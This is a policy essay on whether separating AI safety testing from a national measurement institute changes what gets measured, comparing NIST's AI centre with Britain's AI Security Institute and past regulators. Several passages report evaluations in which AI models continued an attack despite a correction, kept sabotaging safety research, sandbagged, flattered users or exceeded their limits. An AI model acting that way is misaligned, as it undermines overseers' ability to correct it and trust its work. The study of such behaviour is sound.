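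### How far the methods reach

A review by the testing group METR gives a good idea of how much developers can currently show. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model's failure to act as people intend, was low. The argument is a chain of judgements, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that unnoticed severe and general misalignment is very unlikely. The company lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

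In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. Their main reason was the models' limited abilities, and they gave less weight to the safeguards and the training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

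The reviewers therefore relied mostly on the kind of property that people know how to measure. A model that can't carry out a complicated plot is safe in that respect, whatever it tends to do. As models become more capable, this reassurance weakens, and the argument has to depend more on the measurements that METR found inadequate.

Jurkovic and colleagues' review was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it removed none. More access might have raised or lowered their opinion of the methods. Still, Anthropic has its own models, their training records and a strong commercial reason to reassure customers. If Anthropic can't convincingly rule out misalignment, it isn't surprising that a small government centre has no accepted test for it.

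### Comparing money with difficulty

Spending should differ depending on whether a property is neglected or difficult to measure. If it is merely neglected, there will be little money for measuring it, even though researchers can describe the work that needs doing. If it is difficult, well-funded groups will try to measure it and fail to make progress.

This research has some funding. UK AISI announced in February 2026 that its Alignment Project, which funds research on making models act as intended, had chosen its first 60 projects and had £27 million from a group of partners. That is more than three times the US centre's initial budget, though the comparison is loose because the Alignment Project is a grant fund and the US budget paid for a whole institute. Anthropic, UK AISI and METR have all worked on the problem, and none has a measure that the others accept as settling it, which points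 towards difficulty rather than neglect.

But the funding is recent, and a few years without a result is a short time in measurement. Doctors waited about thirty years for the roentgen. To apply the comparison properly, an outsider would need to know how much each institute spent on each property and how hard the problem was judged to be before work began, because afterwards it is too easy to call every unsolved problem hard.

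### Looking for methods that nobody adopted

A second way to tell neglect from difficulty is to look for a workable method outside the US government. If one exists and the US centre hasn't used it, difficulty is a weak explanation for the gap. This test gives different results for two properties that both seem to be missing from the centre's published work.

One such property is whether an AI system says it is an AI when a user asks. This is a small part of deception, but it matters to people who think they are talking to a human, and it is much easier to define than deception in general. The system either says what it is or doesn't, although indirect questions will produce some unclear answers. In June 2026, UK AISI published RealityTest, a benchmark for this property that draws on the ways real users ask and covers five languages in text and speech.

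Each trial is short, so it should be practical to run enough of them to find rare failures. An ordinary user might ask such a question, so a model has less reason to treat it as a test. The US centre already helps the government evaluate AI systems before buying them, and a public agency has good reason to want a chatbot that doesn't pose as a civil servant. None of the three obstacles seems serious here, so the gap looks more like neglect than difficulty. A defender could reply that the benchmark is only six months old and that the centre needn't repeat a partner's work. That would be a good answer if the centre told American buyers to use the British results.

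The other property is resistance to correction. The closest to a direct test may be a small experiment by Järviniemi and colleagues. They added a section to Mythos 5's summary telling it not to attack, on top of the 16 other additions, and it continued in 3 of 25 runs (12%). With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. The correction also appeared in a summary of earlier work, whereas an owner would normally give it as a direct instruction. The researchers were studying one incident and didn't offer the experiment as a general test.

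Related methods are also unfinished. In April 2026 UK AISI tested whether models would continue an attempt to sabotage safety research. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. UK AISI described its techniques as still in development. It had found no sabotage by three Anthropic models in an earlier round, but noted that the test could miss a sophisticated model that acts only when confident of success. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) grades incidents by how deceptive the agent was and how far it knowingly exceeded its limits. The grades help compare known cases, but somebody has to judge what the agent knew, and a collection of incidents doesn't give a failure rate.

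The centre had no finished method to adopt for resistance to correction. Difficulty explains the lack of an accepted measure fairly well, but not why the centre hasn't published a rough attempt. Its staff released their first experiments on hijacked agents in January 2025, when that method was also new, and METR is one of the centre's research partners.

### Comparing institutes

If difficulty alone explained the gaps, institutes with different duties would avoid the same subjects. UK AISI belongs to Britain's science and technology department and does not share NIST's long-standing duty to help manufacturers compete. In the year to October 2026, it published at least ten posts on models' own misconduct or on how well people can oversee them. They covered sabotage, sandbagging, cheating, flattery of users and the attack on the software maintainer. It also worked on subjects that the US centre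 prefers, testing hacking and measuring how much AI helps people at work.

The US centre has worked on cheating and planned research on detecting hidden triggers, but its published list has nothing like the British series. British researchers faced the same three obstacles and still published partial results with warnings, so difficulty can't account for how little the US centre has published on these subjects. Those obstacles can explain why several years of British work have not yet produced a test that others treat as settled.

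The two institutes are hard to compare because they answer to governments with different priorities, and the US centre may test for deception in confidence. As partners, they may also have divided the work informally. Limited access to models is a less convincing explanation for the difference, because the British tests of sabotage and unauthorised attacks used models from American companies, and the US centre has its own agreements with American developers.

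## One body or two: does separating the duties change what is measured?

Britain's AI testing institute is separate from its measurement institute, and has published much more on how models misbehave than the American centre, which is part of NIST. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the separation may not be the reason. Governments that split agencies with conflicting duties in the past got mixed results, so moving the American centre out of NIST might not lead it to publish more of this work.

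### A director with two tasks

Economists have a standard account of why one duty can crowd out another. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who have several tasks, some of which their employer can't measure. One of their examples was a plan to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill pupils in the basic skills tested and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing.

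Suppose, with invented figures, that a laboratory director will willingly work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary. The government wants both calibration and safety research, and values a week's work at $x \times y$, where $x$ and $y$ are the hours spent on each. The director gains nothing by favouring either task, so the government can ask for 20 hours of each and get a value of 400. The government then adds a bonus for every calibration, but it can't add one for safety research, because nobody can tell from a week's results how much the director did. The director now works 50 hours, ten more than before, but spends them all on calibration, so the value falls to $50 \times 0 = 0$.

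This result depends on both tasks being essential. If the government added up the hours, the bonus would raise the value from 40 to 50.

Laboratories usually earn bigger budgets rather than bonuses, but the effect could be similar. Economists at NIST and NPL have mostly counted firms' gains, so a director who wants to impress a finance ministry has a reason to favour work that produces such gains.

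In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer has two remedies. It can stop rewarding the measurable task, which is how they explain why so many people earn fixed wages. Or it can divide the work, giving one person the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong rewards, and another person the tasks that are hard to measure, with weak ones. The second remedy is the theoretical case for two institutes. Holmstrom and Milgrom warned that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can divide tasks, since a factory, for example, can't make one worker responsible for the speed of a job and another for the care taken over it.

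A separate safety institute would also have easy and hard tasks. If ministers judged it by the number of tests it published, its staff would have a reason to test for hacking rather than deception, which is harder to test for. Separation would then keep calibration from displacing safety work, but easier safety tests could still displace the hardest ones.

The same model can favour keeping the tasks together. If the government can measure calibration without error, and the director would do some safety research even without a reward, the best reward for an hour of calibration is

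$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Here $B_1$ is the value to the government of one more hour of calibration, and $B_2$ is the value of one more hour of safety research. The cost to the director of another hour of safety research rises by $C_{22}$ with each hour of safety research already done and by $C_{12}$ with each hour of calibration. Suppose $B_1$, $B_2$ and $C_{22}$ equal 1. The best reward is then 0.5 if calibration tires the director and makes safety research harder, with $C_{12}$ at 0.5, and 1.5 if calibration makes safety research easier, with $C_{12}$ at −0.5.

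So the theory doesn't settle the question until we know whether the two kinds of work help or hinder each other. In the X-ray case they helped, because both needed the same chamber. Trials of productivity and of uplift might help each other similarly. It is less clear that either would help with testing for deception, and all three would compete for the same few specialists.

### Reasons to keep the duties together

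In 1961, when people were suggesting a separate regulator for nuclear power, the staff of a congressional committee made many of the arguments for keeping both duties in one agency. Hogue (2010) quotes their objections in *Reorganization of the Minerals Management Service*. They argued that safety staff in a new agency would find it harder to consult the engineers who developed reactors, that good technical people were scarce and might not want to join an agency that developed nothing, and that an agency responsible only for safety "might come to disregard other considerations".

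The point about staff applies to AI, where a public laboratory competes with rich companies for researchers. An interesting measurement programme may attract people who would not take a narrow inspection job.

Another argument for keeping both duties in one body is access to firms, since companies have voluntarily let NIST test both their face recognition software and their unreleased AI models. But a law or a code can also give a separate body access. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers whose models could pose systemic risks to give outside evaluators free access. Britain's AI institute, which is not part of a measurement institute, has tested American companies' models.

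One argument for a single body is that it can weigh safety against cost, though this argument is weaker for a laboratory than for a regulator. NBS could measure how a nightgown burned and what the flame-retardant treatment did to the cloth, while Congress and the Commerce Department decided how much protection was worth paying for. But the director of a single institute can compare a calibration project with a safety project and move staff between them within a week. With two institutes, a finance ministry makes that comparison once a year at most.

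### Reactors, airlines and oil rigs

The clearest case of a double duty interfering with a measurement is the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). From 1954 the commission had to both promote and regulate commercial nuclear power. Its safety staff wanted to know whether a reactor's emergency cooling would work if a pipe broke and the normal cooling water escaped. In the early 1960s the commission planned an experimental reactor in Idaho to find out. It then moved money from this project and other safety research to a new type of reactor that it hoped would supply almost unlimited energy. Its regulatory staff complained, without success.

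In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran small preliminary tests with an electrically heated model. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The model core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, so the result was far from conclusive. But the commission tried to keep the result from the public, and even from the congressional committee that oversaw its work, because it was seeking the president's support for the new reactor and utilities were pressing for faster licences.

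The delay in Idaho had other causes too, including weak management and a change of design. Still, this is much closer to the feared effect of a double duty than anything in the AD-X2 affair. It also shows a limit of separating duties inside one organisation. Hogue notes that the commission had separated its regulatory staff from its development staff by 1963. That didn't help the regulatory staff when the people who controlled the research budget preferred to spend it on something else.

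Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave its safety duties to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Idaho reactor finally ran its first loss-of-coolant test with a nuclear core in December 1978. The split doesn't fully explain this progress, because the old commission had already begun asking for more safety money after the bad results of 1971. The new regulator also didn't prevent a serious fire at an Alabama plant in 1975 or the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

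In aviation, Congress changed the Federal Aviation Administration's duties without splitting the agency. A section of the U.S. Congress's *104th Congress Public Law 264*, passed in 1996 a few months after an airliner crash in Florida killed 110 people, is headed "Elimination of dual mandate". Vote Smart's *Federal Aviation Authorization Act of 1996* summarises the change as removing the agency's job of promoting the airline industry. The agency still needed manufacturers' expertise after the change, and it let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of checking the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

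The offshore drilling regulator was split and then merged. Until 2010, the Minerals Management Service leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the revenue and policed safety. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 people that April, the Interior Department divided the agency into three. Revenue collection moved to its own office in October 2010, and separate bureaus took over leasing and safety a year later. BOEM, the leasing bureau, still described a "crucial need for information-sharing" among them.

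The new structure didn't quickly produce better measurement. In 2012 Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found missing data and trouble gauging risk, according to Government Executive's *Interior's reorganization after Gulf oil spill falls short* (2012). The safety bureau was then less than a year old, so this was an early judgement. But in 2016 GAO reported that the bureau had no criteria for deciding when to take enforcement action, and called this a long-standing deficiency.

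On 10 July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum put offshore leasing and safety back under one agency. The Department of the Interior's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, blames the separation for duplicate managers and computer systems. It attributes the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster mainly to failures by companies rather than to the old agency's structure. NRDC, an environmental group, replies in *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* that an independent commission had found dangerous conflicts of interest in the old arrangement. Two days before the order, senior Democrats had asked GAO to investigate the merger, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026), from Rep. Jared Huffman's office.

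Burgum kept revenue collection separate to avoid conflicts of interest. His department wanted fewer agencies and said it wanted "energy dominance", but it still thought that the people who collect the money should not also inspect the rigs.

### Scores for 144 agencies

Three cases chosen because something went wrong can't show how agencies with several duties usually perform. In *Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan (2012) looked at 144 US federal agencies. From 2002 to 2008, the White House budget office scored nearly every federal programme on several measures, including how far it met its goals. Carrigan matched 1,062 programmes to their agencies and gave each agency an average score out of 100, weighted by spending.

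| Kind of agency | Agencies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Doesn't regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulates and does something else | 38 | 47.9 |

The mixed agencies scored about 9 points below the others, a gap that would arise by chance less than 2% of the time if there were no real difference. The gap was still about 9.5 points after Carrigan allowed for funding and for differences between departments.

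The mixed agencies did about equally badly on their regulatory programmes, where they averaged 49.0, and on everything else, where they averaged 48.2. These scores don't fit the usual account, in which an agency with conflicting duties sacrifices safety to its other work. Part of the reason for the low scores seems to be confusion among staff. In surveys, 29% of employees at mixed agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32% at the others. But this explained only part of the gap between mixed agencies and the others, and Carrigan (2018), in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, described the mechanisms as less well known than the effect.

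His figures for research are more relevant to NIST. Agencies that combined research programmes with other kinds of work scored 0.7 points higher than the rest, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the margin of error runs from about 8 points worse to 9 points better, so this is weak evidence that combining kinds of work does not lower laboratories' scores.

The scores have other problems. The Cato Institute's *Structured to Fail*, a review of Carrigan's book based on this work, points out that the executive branch was grading its own programmes. Carrigan also found that agencies with a more conservative reputation scored better under President George W. Bush's budget office. The difference between agencies two standard deviations apart in reputation was about as large as the whole penalty for mixing duties. Congress also doesn't assign duties at random, and may give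 several to agencies whose work is already hard to define.

A programme's score depended on whether it met its goals. A measurement institute that never set itself the goal of measuring a hazard would therefore not score lower for ignoring it, and might even score higher for having avoided a difficult job. The data can show that mixed agencies do their chosen work less well, but not what they chose to leave out.

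Carrigan doesn't recommend splitting every mixed agency. Two duties may conflict and still need close coordination, which is harder once they are divided. He also argues that politicians and voters often want the emphasis they later blame on an agency's structure. According to the Cato Institute's review, members of Congress and President Obama had generally praised the offshore regulator before the spill.

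### A forensic institute that Congress never created

A regulator is an imperfect model for a laboratory. A regulator decides whether a particular firm may drill or fly, and leniency benefits that firm immediately, while a laboratory mostly decides what to work on next. If the laboratory chooses badly, the result is a test that never gets developed rather than a dangerous rig that gets approved. A regulator also has legal power over firms, whereas a laboratory often needs their cooperation.

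Forensic science is a closer parallel. In 2009 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the methods police laboratories use to connect a suspect with a crime. It found that only DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to do this consistently and with a high degree of certainty. Police and prosecutors were the main customers for these methods, and a defendant who faced a bad comparison of hairs or bite marks had little influence over the research. The committee asked Congress to create an independent National Institute of Forensic Science.

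The committee did not want the institute in the Justice Department, because that department's main job is to enforce the law. It also considered NIST but turned it down because it thought NIST had too few ties to forensic scientists and too little experience of the field to lead it. NIST's commerce duty was not the reason.

Congress never created the institute. Instead, the Justice Department and NIST set up a joint advisory commission in 2013, and the next year NIST began running a large group of committees on written standards for forensic work. Attorney General Jeff Sessions let the commission's term expire in April 2017, but NIST continued its work. In a review completed in 2023, NIST concluded that bite mark analysis lacks a sufficient scientific foundation, although courts had convicted people on such evidence.

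An institute with a commerce duty was therefore able to publish a damaging verdict on a method that prosecutors had used. This was probably easier because no large industry sells bite-mark analysis and because NIST doesn't answer to the Justice Department. The important factor seems to have been its independence from the customer who would dislike the result. NIST is less independent in AI, where one of its jobs is to help the companies.

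### Four arrangements for measuring AI

Governments have tried several ways of connecting AI testing with their measurement institutes.

| Country | Who does the work | Relation to the measurement institute | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The AI centre | Part of NIST | Hacking, weapons, security, Chinese models |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Separate from NPL, but in the same department | Hacking, weapons, criminal misuse, models' own misconduct |
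| Germany | PTB, for medical AI | Is the measurement institute | Performance on medical data |
| France | INESIA, a network of public bodies | LNE, the metrology laboratory, is a member | Security, performance and reliability |

The British separation is only partial. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) is a public corporation owned by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the AI Security Institute is part of that department. The same ministers therefore oversee both, and they also want British firms to adopt AI. NPL itself has both duties, since it describes its purpose as supporting the country's "prosperity and quality of life". Its work on AI mostly concerns the quality of data and the uncertainty of an algorithm's output, and it helps to run a national hub for AI standards.

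In February 2025 ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. They added a team on criminal misuse that works with the Home Office, and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Unequal treatment by AI systems is not a main subject for NPL either, so dividing the work between two institutes left room for a hazard that neither focuses on.

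PTB is an example of how a combined institute can serve people who aren't its customers. One of its ten divisions covers medical physics and the use of computing in measurement. Its best-known contribution to medical AI is a public collection of almost 22,000 heart recordings from nearly 19,000 patients, with doctors' diagnoses attached. Developers can train a program on most of the recordings and test it on the rest, and their results are comparable because everyone uses the same split. The records include each patient's age and sex, so researchers can check whether a program misses more heart disease in women than in men. PTB also takes part in a European network that helps companies test medical AI before they sell it.

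Commercial and safety demands coincide here too, as in PTB's work on explosion protection, because makers of medical devices need evidence to get their products approved and patients need the devices to work. This record is therefore a poor guide to how PTB would treat a hazard that no approval rule covers.

France announced its network, INESIA, in January 2025. It has no legal identity of its own and brings together the national cybersecurity agency, the computing research institute Inria, a government group that studies digital platforms, and LNE, which tests and certifies products and maintains measurement standards. The prime minister's office for defence and national security steers it jointly with the economy ministry's directorate for business. The French government has thus put an official from each side in charge rather than separating commerce from protection. The arrangement is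 less than two years old, too new to tell whether either side dominates.

The European Union's AI Act also gives metrologists a role. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Its second paragraph requires the European Commission to encourage "benchmarks and measurement methodologies", in cooperation with bodies such as "metrology and benchmarking authorities". That gives institutes like PTB and LNE a legal reason to work on AI. But the Commission only has to "encourage" this work, and the paragraph provides no money, deadline or list of hazards. European institutes could bid for a project on the foundations of AI benchmarks in 2025, but the project didn't win funding. The paragraph also concentrates on accuracy and robustness, so a metrologist could follow it without checking whether a system deceives people.

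### Whether separation explains the British results

The British institute measures properties on which the American centre has published little or nothing, including sabotage, deliberate underperformance and flattery. But the content of each country's programme has not stayed steady even while its structure has, which suggests that separating the duties did not cause this difference.

The American body has been part of NIST, with duties to both commerce and safety, since it began. In late 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it and the British institute published joint pre-release tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Since the change of administration, the reports it lists on individual models have been about Chinese products. The British institute has always been separate from NPL, but it still lost bias from its remit when ministers wanted a different emphasis.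 In both countries, a change in political priorities altered the programme while the structure stayed the same.

Even the American tests of 2024 mainly covered dangerous abilities, such as hacking and biology, not deception, so politics can't explain the whole difference between the two countries. Money may explain some of it, since in 2023 the British government gave the task force that became its institute an initial £100 million, more than ten times the American institute's first budget.

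The two bodies also began with different ideas of the problem. Britain set up its institute around an international summit on the dangers of advanced AI, and recruited people who had worked on those dangers. Researchers tend to study what they already think is important, so a group with the same interests inside NPL might have produced much the same papers.

National pride may also play a part. Most of the leading Western models come from American companies. A British official who publishes a finding that one of these models sabotages its users' work embarrasses a foreign firm, while an American official who does so embarrasses a firm that the White House wants to see dominate the world. Moving the American centre out of NIST wouldn't change that. One test would be how the British institute behaves if a company based in Britain, with strong support from ministers, becomes a leader in the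 field.

Separation may still have helped. Nobody asked the British institute to be industry's main contact in government or to oppose foreign regulation, so its staff don't have to reconcile those jobs with publishing bad news about a company's product. This advantage seems plausible but fairly small. Nobody can estimate its size by comparing only one separate institute with one combined one, especially when the two differ in at least three other ways.

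### Changes short of a new agency

An American version of the British arrangement would also face a legal problem. When Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, it could expect commissioners to have some protection from the president. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists policy memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced the independence of federal agencies. If so, a separate AI safety agency would have its own name and budget but might follow a president's wishes as closely as the present centre does.

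Congress could instead reserve part of NIST's AI budget for hazards that no company or security agency has asked about. This deals directly with the problem in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, because a director who can't move the money to calibration won't be tempted to. European institutes already do something similar by setting aside part of a research competition for health or regulation. The Atomic Energy Commission's experience suggests that the law would have to forbid transfers, since its regulatory staff had a project but lost the funds for it.

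A reserved fund would have to be fairly large to pay for the hardest tests. If Congress set aside 20% of a $10 million budget, the centre would have $2 million a year. Running 30,000 long trials at $168 each would cost about $5 million, or two and a half years of the fund. The fund could easily pay for short tests, such as checking whether a chatbot admits to being an AI. These would be a sensible start, as long as nobody mistook them for tests of deception in general.

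A list of hazards in the statute would last longer than an annual budget. NIST's law already has sections on fire and building failures, and the fire programme has continued for half a century. But legislators can list only hazards they already know about. A list from 2020 would probably have included biased face recognition but not AI agents that attack software projects. A better law might require the institute to propose changes every two years and to report any listed hazard it doesn't know how to measure. Without money, even a good list may achieve little, as NBS found with the eight laws of the 1960s.

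The cheapest change would be to make the institute publish a yearly list of the measurements people had requested, who had requested them, which ones it had accepted and why it had refused the others. It could mark each refusal as too expensive, too difficult or outside its duties, and withhold details that would help an attacker. Outsiders could then begin to tell whether a measurement was missing because the institute had neglected it or because it was difficult, which is nearly impossible to tell from a list of finished projects. Patients' groups and trade unions would also learn that they are allowed to request measurements. Hogue includes reporting requirements among the tools that Congress can use to control an agency with competing missions, but adds that some commentators find such reports burdensome and that Congress doesn't always use them. A short public register might avoid both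 problems if journalists and researchers read it.

Congress could also protect a safety unit without moving it. After the financial crisis, Congress created a consumer protection bureau that was formally inside the Federal Reserve but had a single purpose and its own head, appointed by the president. A similar unit at NIST could use the same computers, statisticians and company agreements as the rest of the institute, while its director answered separately for safety work. The unit would need control of its own research money, which the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff lacked.

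Garcia and Siegel Singh's clearinghouse would instead separate the company from its auditor. At present, AI developers test their own models or choose the firm that does it, and an auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. Under the proposal, a federal body would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from companies that opted in, and assign an auditor to each job. The memo compares this with the auditing of company accounts, which outside auditors check under the oversight of an independent board.

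Assigning auditors neutrally would make individual results more trustworthy. It would do less to improve the choice of what to measure, because auditors can only apply tests that exist. Companies that expected a bad result could also decline to join, unless customers, insurers or the law made an audit worth having. Somebody would also have to write the minimum standards, and if those covered hacking and weapons but not deception, even an entirely independent auditor could pass a model without testing it for deception. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal would therefore work better if the clearinghouse could spend some of its fees on new tests, including ones that no fee-paying company had requested.
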